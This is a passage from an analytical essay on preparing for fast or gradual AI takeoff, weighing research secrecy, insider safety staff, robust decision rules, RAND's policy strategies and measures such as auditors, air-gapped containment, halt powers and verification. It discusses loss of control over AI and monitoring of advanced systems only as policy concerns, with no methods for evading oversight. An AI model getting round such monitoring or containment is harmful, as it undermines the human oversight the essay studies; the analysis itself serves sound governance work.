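The best remaining argument for secrecy as preparation for a sudden takeoff comes from Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He argued that publishing algorithms and code would narrow the gaps between competing developers. Suppose developers can finish a safety method only once the rest of the system works, and finishing it takes six months. A company with a one-year lead can wait and still be first, but a company with a one-month lead that waited would fall behind a rival that might be less careful, and a sudden takeoff could be over within those six months.

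Bostrom also gives a deliberately simple model of who wins. Suppose building advanced AI takes k separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. In y years, a lone researcher has all of them with probability

(1 − e^(−ry))^k.

Suppose AI needs five ideas, and a team finds ideas at a rate proportional to its size. If a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any one idea in the time available, the chance of finding all five is about 1 in 128,000. A team of ten has about a 10% chance. If others publish four of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises to 9.5% and the team's to 63%. Among a hundred people working alone, at least one would then almost certainly succeed. Bostrom concluded that if chips are plentiful and one last idea sets off an intelligence explosion, openness makes it more likely that a small group controls the future.

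This is a serious reason to keep some ideas private, but it applies to a narrow case. Today's frontier companies depend on enormous computing power, which a lone researcher would not get from any published idea. Publication could still help a well-funded rival a few months behind.

MIRI and Bostrom disagree about how a long wait affects the case for secrecy. MIRI's Soares thought it made publishing more dangerous, because other developers would have time to build on the ideas. Bostrom thought it made publishing safer, because the ideas would have spread anyway before the final stage of the race. Soares worried about how fast the whole field moves, while Bostrom cared more about the gap between leader and followers. Bostrom suggested that a project might start open and become secretive at the right moment, though it could easily miss that moment in a sudden takeoff.

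Openness also has safety benefits. Bostrom argued that developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because they get more objective feedback about performance. Outsiders may correct that optimism. A group that cares unusually strongly about safety might do better without outsiders, but Bostrom noted that most groups will think they are such a group. He considered openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else.

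Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism from outside and show donors that its work deserved support. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the policy would still speed up the research overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the main private project had "largely failed". Soares couldn't say whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Most difficult research fails, published or not, so this doesn't show that secrecy was the cause. But outsiders might have found a flaw in the theory earlier, and they couldn't learn much from the failure without seeing the details. By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and public outreach, where it needed the trust of people who had been unable to read most of that research.

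### Ten people in the room

The case for insider positions depends more directly on speed. If takeoff lasts three months, a legislature will probably not pass a law in time, and an outside researcher may never see the system that matters. Employees who already have access could monitor it, warn managers or refuse to continue. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends acting before takeoff to make it more likely that the politicians and company chiefs with power over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. Some preparations, such as agreements to share power, can only be made in advance.

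Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, argues for taking insider positions at a rushed, careless AI company. He imagines a company that talks about AI risk now and then, but where only ten employees take seriously the danger that its AI systems might pursue goals of their own. These ten have little political capital, but they can collect evidence of danger, add safety measures and do alignment research as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Their measures must take few resources and not get in anyone's way. Shlegeris imagines them using 3% of the company's computing power and getting help from many more worried people outside. He thinks they could reduce the risk substantially compared with having no such employees.

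Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* doubted much of this. One thought that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work, although checking records of the company's own AI use afterwards might disrupt it very little. The same commenter estimated that the team would probably get about 0.3% of computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, and expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual hustle and political skill.

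Another commenter suggested that a company might automate so much of its work that a tiny trusted group could build superintelligence in secret. This is a strong objection to relying on insiders in a sudden takeoff, because the automation that makes takeoff fast could also exclude most employees from the work. Safety staff may also leave before they are needed. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left.

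If takeoff is gradual, the main drawback of insider positions is that insiders help the company. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career-advice guide, the great majority of jobs at these companies speed up the development of dangerous AI. Even alignment work can do this. The training method that made chatbots follow instructions also made them more useful, which attracted more investment and research. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, and it recommends some safety, governance and security jobs. It rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, since a company usually hires the person it expects to do it best.

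Insiders also give up some independence. The guide warns that colleagues may gradually persuade a newcomer to take the risks less seriously, and that governments and independent testers may distrust someone who still owns company shares. These drawbacks are smaller for someone who joins a government. An official who learns how to order a halt doesn't improve any company's next model, and the skill would be useful at any takeoff speed.

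### Both strategies under the three rules

The mixed plan from the earlier examples scores 25 in a sudden takeoff and 70 in a gradual one. Suppose it starts with all research public and no safety staff inside the companies. The table shows how the scores change if the planner adds a little or a lot of either secrecy or insider staff. The scores are invented, on the assumption that a few private results or a few insiders provide most of the benefit.

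| Version of the mixed plan | Score if sudden | Score if gradual | Largest regret | Expected score at 20% sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 25 | 70 | 6 | **61** |
| Hold back only risky results | 29 | 68 | **2** | 60.2 |
| Keep results private by default | **31** | 58 | 12 | 52.6 |
| No insiders | 25 | 70 | 8 | 61 |
| A few insiders | 31 | 69 | **2** | **61.4** |
| Most safety researchers go inside | **33** | 60 | 10 | 54.6 |

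Each version's regret is relative only to the other two versions of the same strategy. Under maximin, the best choices are to keep work private by default and to send most researchers inside, because each raises the worst score by another two points. But each loses nine or ten points in a gradual takeoff, which is hard to reconcile with Rawls's condition that the gains given up matter little.

Minimax regret selects the limited version of each strategy. Under expected value, holding back risky results is worthwhile if the chance of a sudden takeoff is above 33%, and having a few insiders is worthwhile if it is above about 14%. Making either strategy the main plan is worthwhile only if that chance is above 80%.

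In general, suppose a step adds h points in a sudden takeoff and costs c points in a gradual one. Expected value favours it when the probability of a sudden takeoff is above

c / (h + c).

If the planner can recover a share v of the cost after seeing that takeoff is gradual, the cost falls from c to (1 − v)c. Recovering half of the two points lost by holding back risky results would lower the threshold from 33% to 20%. If she could recover everything, she should take any step that helps in a sudden takeoff, even if a sudden takeoff is very unlikely.

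Shlegeris's advice supports the assumption that the first insiders matter most. He usually urges people to stay at a company that has very few safety staff, but he doesn't apply his argument to Anthropic, where many people would already try to implement reasonable safety measures. It is less clear that a small amount of secrecy also achieves most of the benefit, because someone would have to recognise the risky results in advance, which Soares thought was very hard.

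### Can a planner change her mind?

Secrecy looks easy to reverse, because MIRI could publish a private result at any time but could never withdraw a public one. Bostrom notes that if opening up is easier than closing down, a project that starts open gives up a valuable option. Soares also wanted to stay free to choose which results to develop and whom to tell.

But publishing a result five years late doesn't undo the harm of the delay. Soares acknowledged that delay gives others less time to build on the work and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering it. If the researchers were working from a mistaken theory, they also can't get back the years they spent on it without outside criticism.

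Secrecy can also hide the evidence that should lead a planner to end it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, pointed out that gradual progress looks instantaneous to the public if a company keeps it private, and gave the example of the AI system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. If several AI companies hid their progress, governments could mistake a gradual takeoff for a sudden one and miss much of the time they had to prepare.

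An insider can resign, but the company keeps whatever she built. High pay that rewards staying also makes it hard to leave. OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and stopped only in May 2024, after a public outcry. Still, some insiders have used their experience well elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

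Before choosing secrecy or an insider position, a planner can make the choice easier to reverse. She could publish each private result after two years unless an outside reviewer objects, which would also address Bostrom's worry that groups overrate their own motives. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness for model weights based on tested risk, and researchers could sort their results similarly. An employee could write down which events would make her resign and give the list to a friend outside the company.

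### When a limited share fails

Uncertainty can justify limited and reversible use of secrecy or insider positions, but it doesn't by itself justify making either the main plan. A planner who says that nobody can rule out a sudden takeoff must also admit that nobody can rule out a gradual one, where heavy secrecy and a field full of company employees do the most damage. She could defend either strategy as the main plan if she had good evidence that a sudden takeoff was more than 80% likely, but she would then be relying on that evidence, not on uncertainty.

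This conclusion holds even if each extra unit of a strategy does as much good as the one before. Suppose full secrecy gains 6 points in a sudden takeoff and loses 12 in a gradual one, and partial secrecy gains and loses in proportion. Minimax regret then recommends a share of

6 / (6 + 12),

or one third. Expected value recommends no secrecy below 67% and full secrecy above it, so it never supports a compromise, but it still supports full secrecy only if a sudden takeoff is fairly likely.

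The case for a limited share fails if a strategy works only on a large scale. If a few insiders achieve nothing, sending them scores 25 in a sudden takeoff and 69 in a gradual one, which is worse than sending nobody. The planner then has to choose between sending nobody and sending most of the field. Sending nobody is the minimax-regret choice, and it also has the higher expected value unless a sudden takeoff is more than about 56% likely. The commenters who doubted that ten people could change a careless company were in effect making this objection, and only experience inside such companies could settle it.

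Secrecy can also do harm in a sudden takeoff. If the leading company needs a safety method that has been kept private, full secrecy might score 22 in that scenario instead of 31. Publishing everything would then be better in both scenarios, so even a maximin planner would reject full secrecy.

Shlegeris's ten insiders would depend on this kind of openness, because he wants them to import methods that researchers elsewhere develop. MIRI left room for an exception, since Soares was willing to share work with a project that was committed to the common good and took security seriously. But a rushed and careless company, where the ten would need the most help, would not qualify.

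## Which preparations hold up at any takeoff speed?

A planner who can't defend any odds for a sudden takeoff can still check whether a plan would have tolerable results in both a sudden and a gradual takeoff. A robust preparation does acceptably well in every scenario she takes seriously, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them. In the running example, the mixed plan comes second in both scenarios.

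### Good enough in every scenario

The best-known method for finding such plans is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, an American policy research institute. Water agencies, among others, have used it to plan for droughts. Analysts start with a few candidate plans, rather than the usual agreed forecast, and use a computer to test each plan in a great many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which a plan gives unacceptable results, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. Officials then see where each plan still fails and what it would cost to fix. They need to discuss probabilities only at the end, to decide whether the remaining bad futures are likely enough to worry about.

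Nobody has a model of takeoff worth running thousands of times, but a planner can follow the same steps by hand. She begins with a broad list of scenarios. The workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. She then decides the worst outcome she would accept in each scenario.

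Suppose she requires at least 20 points in a sudden takeoff and at least 60 in a gradual one. Sudden-first scores 50 in a gradual takeoff and gradual-first scores 10 in a sudden one, so only the mixed plan, which scores 25 and 70, meets both requirements. Sudden-first also passed in the earlier example, which had a single floor of 20.

The mixed plan is the only one to pass whenever the sudden floor is above 10 and no higher than 25, and the gradual floor is above 50 and no higher than 70. Officials could therefore disagree a good deal about what is tolerable and still pick the same plan. If they raised the sudden floor to 28 and kept the gradual one at 60, no plan would pass, and they would know they had to find a better plan or accept a worse result. Maximin and minimax regret would not give them this warning, because those rules always select a plan, even when every option is very bad.

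Adding a decoy doesn't change the choice here either. The sudden-only plan, which changed the choice under minimax regret, scores 0 in a gradual takeoff. That is below the floor, so the mixed plan remains the choice.

Robust satisficing means choosing a plan that is good enough across many futures. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have examined whether it is a sound rule of rational choice, and they discuss two difficulties. One is that the rule may depend on hidden probabilities. The other is that it is unclear why anyone should settle for a good enough plan when they could look for the best plan and count robustness among its merits.

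The problem of hidden probabilities arises when no plan passes in every scenario and the planner counts passes. With floors of 28 and 60, each of the three plans passes in one scenario. If she splits the gradual takeoff into a ten-year and a thirty-year version with the same scores, mixed and gradual-first pass in two scenarios out of three. If she instead splits the sudden takeoff into one lasting a week and one lasting a month, sudden-first passes in two out of three. The count changes with how she divides the scenarios, even though the world is the same, because counting them equally treats them as equally likely. That is the kind of claim she was trying to avoid. A plan that passes in every scenario doesn't have this problem, because it would pass however she weighted them.

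The other difficulty is that several plans may clear the floors. A second compromise could score 24 in a sudden takeoff and 78 in a gradual one. Like the mixed plan, it clears the floors of 20 and 60, but it scores one point lower in a sudden takeoff and eight points higher in a gradual one, and most people would prefer it. Floors are therefore better for ruling out plans than for choosing among those that remain. To choose, a planner could use minimax regret, or expected value over whatever range of odds people accept.

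### Too slow for 2027, or finished by 2028

Mowshowitz has a similar but rougher test. Reacting to METR's November report, he wrote that a plan isn't good if it needs more time than very fast progress in 2027 would allow, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

This is mainly a test about timelines, but it catches failures that a planner would miss by considering only takeoff speed. Suppose a government is choosing how to staff an office that inspects AI companies. It could train specialist inspectors, who would start work in 2029. It could borrow experts from other departments for a task force that ends in December 2027. Or it could start the task force now and train inspectors to take over from it.

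| Plan | Sudden takeoff in 2027 | Gradual takeoff from 2027 | Any takeoff from 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train inspectors | Too late | Late but useful | Ready |
| Temporary task force | Ready | Ends too soon | Gone |
| Task force, then inspectors | Ready | Ready | Ready |

The third plan holds up at any takeoff speed because it funds both of the others. Robustness often costs money in this way, and a government with a fixed budget would have to give up something else.

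Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. By his own standard, then, every existing plan fails in at least one scenario he considers realistic, though unlikely. Unless someone finds a much better safety method within a year, only plans that include some way to slow development could meet that standard.

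### RAND's case for keeping options open

In September 2026, RAND applied similar reasoning to American AI policy as a whole in a strategy called "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who helped to write GovAI's paper. By his account, too much is unknown about the next stage of takeoff for anyone to say which strategy is best, so the United States should spend money now to keep several available.

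RAND's researchers set out seven such strategies. Under Dominance, the United States leads and suppresses other countries' programmes, while under Co-Development it builds safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China. Under Deterrence, it stops its own most advanced work and uses national power against foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. Moratorium is a verifiable worldwide halt to development above set thresholds. Preparedness relies on voluntary commitments, testing, incident reports and the capacity to recover from accidents. Acceleration relies on markets and rapid trial and error to make AI safe as a by-product of making it useful. Continuity of Society involves building self-sustaining settlements where some people might survive if everything else failed.

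Which of these is best depends on five things that nobody knows.

| Unknown | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to be worth the risk? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and using advanced AI is more attractive | Restrain it, suppress it or protect civilisation in some other way |
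| Can rivals cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint needs coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense, if it can keep the lead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can governments suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Some will press ahead while others hold back |

Takeoff speed affects several of the answers, though it isn't on this list. A sudden takeoff would make a decisive lead easier to gain and would leave rivals less time to negotiate. A gradual takeoff would therefore make cooperation somewhat more feasible.

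Freedom of Action has four elements, which RAND considers worth pursuing whichever strategy turns out to be right. The government would invest in AI safety, in tools that preserve people's control over their lives, and in ways to share the gains. It would build a security system for AI, including ways to monitor advanced systems at home and abroad and the computing power behind them, and technology to check agreements. It would overhaul the existing national security agencies. It would also help citizens, companies and officials respond to change, partly by writing plans for crises. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), published in March by other RAND researchers, took a similar position, making a global security architecture a condition for building a good relationship between people and AI. Because both groups work for RAND, their agreement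 is weaker support than agreement from outsiders would be.

All this would be expensive, though Clark gives no total. His main lesson is that the United States would have to spend a lot of money even just to keep its choices open. He compares present policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Clark helps run a company that develops AI, so he has an interest in the subject, but hardly one that favours slowing AI down.

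A planner can estimate roughly when an option is worth keeping. Suppose it costs c points a year to maintain and would add h points in a sudden takeoff. It pays for itself if the chance of a sudden takeoff in any given year is above

c / h.

A standing team that can halt a training run might take 0.2 points a year to maintain and add 10 if needed, so a 2% annual chance of needing it would justify it. A network of hardened settlements might take 3 points a year and add 20, which would require a 15% annual chance. Planners who disagree about the odds can therefore agree more easily on preparations that take few points to maintain.

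Some options also undermine others. If the United States prepared openly to bomb foreign data centres, it would find it harder to persuade China to build superintelligence jointly. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that a country probably couldn't switch from a global moratorium to a bid for strategic advantage. It expects cooperative development to work well if AI is more than twenty years away, and favours a moratorium or a bid for advantage if time is short and alignment is moderately difficult. The choice among these strategies is therefore presumably not robust, though the elements that support many of them might be.

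RAND aims to secure American advantage as well as human survival, and a rival government could see preparations for the first as a threat to the second. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to avoid this. They see serious danger in an all-out race driven by the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate for good, and they would rely on resilience to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. A country that can absorb a shock has less reason to strike preemptively.

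### Seven measures and four questions

Judging individual measures is easier than judging whole strategies. For each measure, a planner can ask whether it could be ready before a sudden takeoff, whether it would be useful in a gradual one, whether it would make a sudden takeoff more likely, and whether she could undo it.

In 2025, Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI might bring a century of technological progress within a few years, and with it hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies, claims on resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. They argue that aligning superintelligence won't solve all of these problems, though many people who expect superintelligence assume it will, because some challenges will arrive before it can help and some chances to act will close early. A preparation is therefore urgent if helpful AI would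 come too late to do it. For example, countries might agree on how to share resources in space while nobody can reach them, but find it much harder once somebody can.

The measures below come mostly from GovAI, which recommends that governments find out how far AI has automated AI research, develop ways to steer or limit an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for the effects.

#### Seeing what is happening

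GovAI wants the leading companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Companies could start within months, since Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of these figures. In a gradual takeoff, the reports would show officials which sectors and skills were changing. A planner could also learn from them which scenario she was in and move money from one kind of preparation to the other.

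Reports are useful only if they arrive in time. Suppose takeoff lasts 90 days. If the signs of it appear just after a quarterly report, officials might wait 90 days for the next one, take 30 to analyse it and 60 to agree on a response, a total of 180 days. With monthly reports, a week of analysis and two days for an official who already has the power to act, the longest delay would be 39 days, leaving 51 to respond. Settling the decision in advance accounts for 58 of the 141 days saved.

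Published figures might encourage a race, since they show every company who is ahead. Companies could instead report them to a regulator in confidence, but rivals would then learn less about whether others were holding back. OpenAI explains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it chose to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, because it hoped to help create a shared measure of AI progress, even though the figures were commercially sensitive.

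Embedded auditors, who work inside a company, can check what it reports. They need to be in place before a sudden takeoff begins, because METR's researchers needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to produce their estimate, and the takeoff might end before auditors who arrived later could finish. Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators and Altman's promise to match it suggest that their two companies could do this quickly. Companies also shouldn't be able to keep crucial evidence from the government. Giving auditors a legal right to show a regulator what METR had to leave out of its public report would help prevent that.

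Players in RAND's crisis exercises made a related recommendation. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* advises governments to build their own capacity to test advanced AI so that they don't have to rely on what companies tell them. Auditing doesn't obviously speed up takeoff, and a government could stop it at any time. Its main weakness is that auditors who spend years among a company's staff may come to share their views. Rotating auditors regularly would reduce this risk.

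#### Locking the doors

AI developers need security to prevent theft and, increasingly, to contain AI systems. GovAI proposes that companies do AI research in isolated environments, such as air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Companies could tighten staff access and cut some connections within months. Protection against a determined foreign intelligence service would probably take years because it would require new buildings and different hardware.

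Good security would be useful in a gradual takeoff too. It also makes slowing down easier, because a company whose model is easy to steal might lose its whole lead during a pause. But strong security can also hide a crash programme, and a rival that can't see inside may assume one is under way. A planner can reduce this danger by pairing security with auditors who can report on the company's general conduct without revealing the model weights. Most security rules are easy to relax later, though researchers will complain about lost time while the rules are in force.

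#### Planning for a crisis

GovAI recommends emergency plans for major AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological incidents, disruption of the labour market, international instability, and loss of control over AI. Most of the evidence about such plans comes from RAND's crisis games. Players face an emergency that also signals progress towards transformative AI, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them through what it means and how to respond (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

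*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before the crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploited American anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

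RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and the economic report each draw on 26 games. One scenario appears in both, so the two sets probably overlap. The games begin with a crisis for which governments are unprepared, so it isn't surprising that players ask for more preparation. The games are better evidence of which gaps experienced officials notice than of whether filling them would work.

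Still, emergency plans are worth making even without strong evidence, because they take little effort to prepare. The economic report recommends emergency spending powers that legislators approve in advance and that take effect only if job losses pass a set threshold. If takeoff is gradual and job losses never reach the threshold, the country has lost little beyond the time spent writing the law. The same design would work for an order to halt a training run.

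Emergency powers need limits. An official who can shut down a laboratory in an emergency might do it for political reasons, and governments don't always give up emergency powers when the emergency ends. A law could make the powers expire every two years unless the legislature renewed them. GovAI also wants citizens and branches of government to be able to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

#### Slowing down, and proving it

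In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, uses "capability restraint" to mean people's ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. He lists it alongside progress in making AI safe and the ability to judge how much risk a given step involves.

A company can rehearse a halt without stopping anything important, so being able to halt is different from halting. GovAI proposes that governments monitor high-stakes experiments, build the option to shut them down, set safety requirements for continuing, and limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The speed limit is the boldest of these because it would act on takeoff speed itself. If it capped progress at twice the usual rate, ten years' worth of ordinary progress would take at least five years, even if the technology allowed it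 to happen faster.

Limiting the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure it. OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the most promising basis for shared thresholds when used alongside other tests. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI also proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety methods improve. But a model might become much better at long tasks through later training without predicting text much better, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss some dangerous progress. Companies would also have a reason to improve their models in ways the measure didn't detect.

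One company could halt its own work before a sudden takeoff, as the 2026 pauses show, but getting every rival to halt would be much harder. OpenAI reports that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were following similar standards. A company can lift a pause at any time, but it can't get back the lead it lost. If chips accumulate during the pause, the next step in AI development may be larger.

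Rivals would find it easier to hold back if they could check on each other. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that each choose how closely to supervise their own AI industry, beyond what their domestic policy requires. They then decide repeatedly, until human-level AI arrives, whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. The researchers find that a state can't prove it is complying if it can't see what its own industry is doing. They recommend registers of computing power, licences, inspections and incident reports, along with technology that demonstrates compliance without revealing secrets.

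They also find that checking loses its force when human-level AI seems close, because too little time remains to punish a cheat. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose cheating gains a state G points, its rival detects it with probability q, and punishment then costs L points a month for the N months that remain. Holding back is the better choice if

q × L × N ≥ G.

If G is 6, L is 1 and the rival has an even chance of noticing, the agreement holds only while at least twelve months remain. Certain detection would cut that to six months, so with three months left the agreement would fail even then. Fear of catastrophe helps somewhat, because a state that would share in the disaster gains less by cheating, but judging by RAND's model, this won't stop a state that mainly wants to arrive first. The researchers therefore recommend arranging in advance for penalties that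 would still matter after human-level AI arrives. For instance, states could agree that a cheat would lose its share of the benefits, if they could find a way to enforce this.

Verification technology is thus least useful in the situation that worst-case planners fear most, unless states have already built it and have an agreement that uses it. That is a reason to start early, since the better tools will probably take years to develop. They are unlikely to help if takeoff begins suddenly in 2027, but if it begins in 2032, work done now might determine whether restraint is possible.

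#### Defending against attack

Defences against biological and cyber attack are valuable at any takeoff speed, because pandemics and hackers existed before advanced AI. Good hospital backups and laboratories that can identify a new virus quickly would be useful even without it. RAND (2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree strongly about the speed of progress.

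Jackson (2026) adds an economic argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Drawing on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex technologies inevitably have accidents, he describes AI competition as a marathon won by whoever gains most after subtracting the costs of accidents and misuse. Small advantages can compound. If AI would add 8% a year to two economies of equal size, but accidents take away one percentage point in one country and three in the other, the first economy will be about 46% larger after twenty years.

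A sudden takeoff would not leave twenty years for the gap to grow, and after one year it would be only about 2%. But Jackson also argues, in a paper for RAND, that resilience matters more as accidents become more severe and spread more easily between systems. In the worst futures, it could decide whether a country survives. Much the same investment in resilience therefore makes sense at any takeoff speed, though for different reasons.

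Governments could repair known software faults and stockpile protective equipment within a year, but new vaccine factories would take longer. Unlike biological defences, cyber defence can also affect takeoff speed, because the best tools for finding software faults may be powerful AI systems, and a company can present a stronger model as a defensive necessity.

#### How the measures compare

The table gives a judgement on each measure. It includes investment in chips and electricity for comparison, because some people list it as a safe preparation.

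| Measure | Ready before a sudden takeoff? | Useful in a gradual one? | Makes a sudden one likelier? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on research automation | Yes | Yes | Slightly, if public | Yes, apart from published data |
| Embedded auditors | Yes, if they start now | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
| Security at developers | Partly | Yes | Slightly, if it hides a race | Mostly |
| Emergency response plans | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Yes, if the powers expire |
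| Ability to slow AI progress | In one company; harder across rivals | Yes | Less likely, unless chips pile up | Yes, but not a lost lead |
| Technology to verify agreements | Not by 2027 | Yes | Less likely | Mostly |
| Biological and cyber defences | Partly | Yes | Cyber perhaps, biological no | Money is gone, equipment keeps its use |
| Chips and electricity | Mostly too slow | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

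Auditors and emergency plans hold up best and are among the cheapest preparations. Verification technology is the furthest from ready, but that is a weak reason to drop it, since every year of delay pushes it back further. The ability to slow AI progress is the hardest preparation to judge, because so much depends on what rivals do.

### Is any preparation free of regret?

In an earlier issue of his newsletter, Clark listed four "no regret" actions of his own, which he thought useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040: building up independent organisations that test AI, having governments monitor its effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and electricity generation, and improving security at the leading developers. Three of the four do well in the table or resemble measures that do. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr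 and Agachi, 2025) likewise proposes several "no-regret steps" as the foundation of an American strategy.

An action has no regret only if nothing else would have done better in any scenario. Suppose auditors would add 2 points in a sudden takeoff and 1 in a gradual one, so paying for them is better than doing nothing in both cases. If the same money spent on cyber defences would add 1 point in a sudden takeoff and 3 in a gradual one, choosing auditors has a regret of 2 points in a gradual takeoff. Almost every preparation uses money or skilled people that something else could use, so "low regret" is more accurate than "no regret". Deciding in advance who may order a halt probably has as little regret as any real measure can.

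Investment in chips and electricity is the weakest item on Clark's list. It brings economic benefits at any takeoff speed, and a country with its own factories is less exposed to a war or a blockade. But a shortage of computing power is one of the main things that would slow an intelligence explosion, and new data centres would ease that shortage. A chip factory is also hard to reverse, unlike an audit, because its owners will want to keep it running.

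A planner can work out how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. If a measure adds b points in either scenario and raises the chance of a sudden takeoff by Δ, then it is worth doing only if

b > Δ × (gradual score − sudden score).

The mixed plan scores 45 points more in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one. If chip investment added 3 points in either case, a rise of about 6.7 percentage points in the chance of a sudden takeoff would cancel that gain, whatever the initial chance. Conversely, a measure whose only effect was to lower that chance by about 6.7 percentage points would add 3 points to the plan's expected score.

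Defenders of the investment can argue that chips would be made somewhere anyway, and that it is better to make them where a cautious government can regulate them. That may be true of some factories, but it is a weaker defence of expanding the total supply, which would benefit companies such as Clark's. A government could, for example, approve new data centres only if their owners accepted inspection and a tested way to shut them down.

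Clark wrote that the actions on his list would almost certainly not be sufficient if powerful systems came by the end of 2026 or in 2027. People who believed in such short timelines might have to take bolder steps that they would regret if they were wrong. His example was dramatising specific misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention. If the misuse didn't happen, policymakers might ignore later warnings, and if the demonstration was too vivid, it might prompt somebody to attempt the misuse.

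His worry is reasonable, because a set of cheap measures can meet every criterion and still be too small. Testing organisations and better security don't stop a company from automating its research. A planner who includes a sudden takeoff in 2027 among her scenarios, and sets a demanding minimum outcome for it, may find that no low-regret package achieves that minimum and that she has to consider measures she might regret.

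A planner can prepare some bold steps without taking them yet. A government might pass a law now that stops new training runs if AI does more than a set share of a company's research without close supervision and the company's auditors can't confirm that the AI is still under control. If takeoff is gradual and safety work keeps up, the law does nothing. Some risk remains, since officials may set the trigger too high or back down when it is reached. This approach also doesn't work for every bold step, since a public warning can't be partly issued and an international treaty takes years to negotiate.

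### Betting on one deal

AI 2040's *Plan A* depends far more on a single course of action. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast takeoff for the AI Futures Project, and Ryan Greenblatt, who defended work on short timelines against Ord. They think the current race would probably end with people losing control of AI or with a tiny group controlling the world, so they recommend an international deal to delay superintelligence and present a scenario of how it might work.

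In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Without the deal, AI would have fully automated its own research in 2030. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public so that governments can see what is happening and enforce limits, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also accept a form of mutual deterrence in which each could destroy the others' computing power. The authors recommend the deal and predict only its later effects. They also compare it with four other possible US responses, called Plans B, C, D and S.

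Proponents of a test called scenario scrutiny argue that most AI policy proposals fail it. Someone who tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which a proposal succeeds usually finds that it is less likely to work than it seemed, or that its side effects are worse. The test resembles the search for failures in robust decision making, a RAND method, but it follows one future closely instead of trying thousands. A detailed story can reveal a missing step that a table of scores would hide, but it can't show how the plan would do in other futures.

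If the deal held, Plan A would turn a potentially sudden takeoff into a gradual one, which no emergency plan can do. Public research would also remove the secrecy that makes rivals fear the worst and give safety researchers everywhere access to the same evidence.

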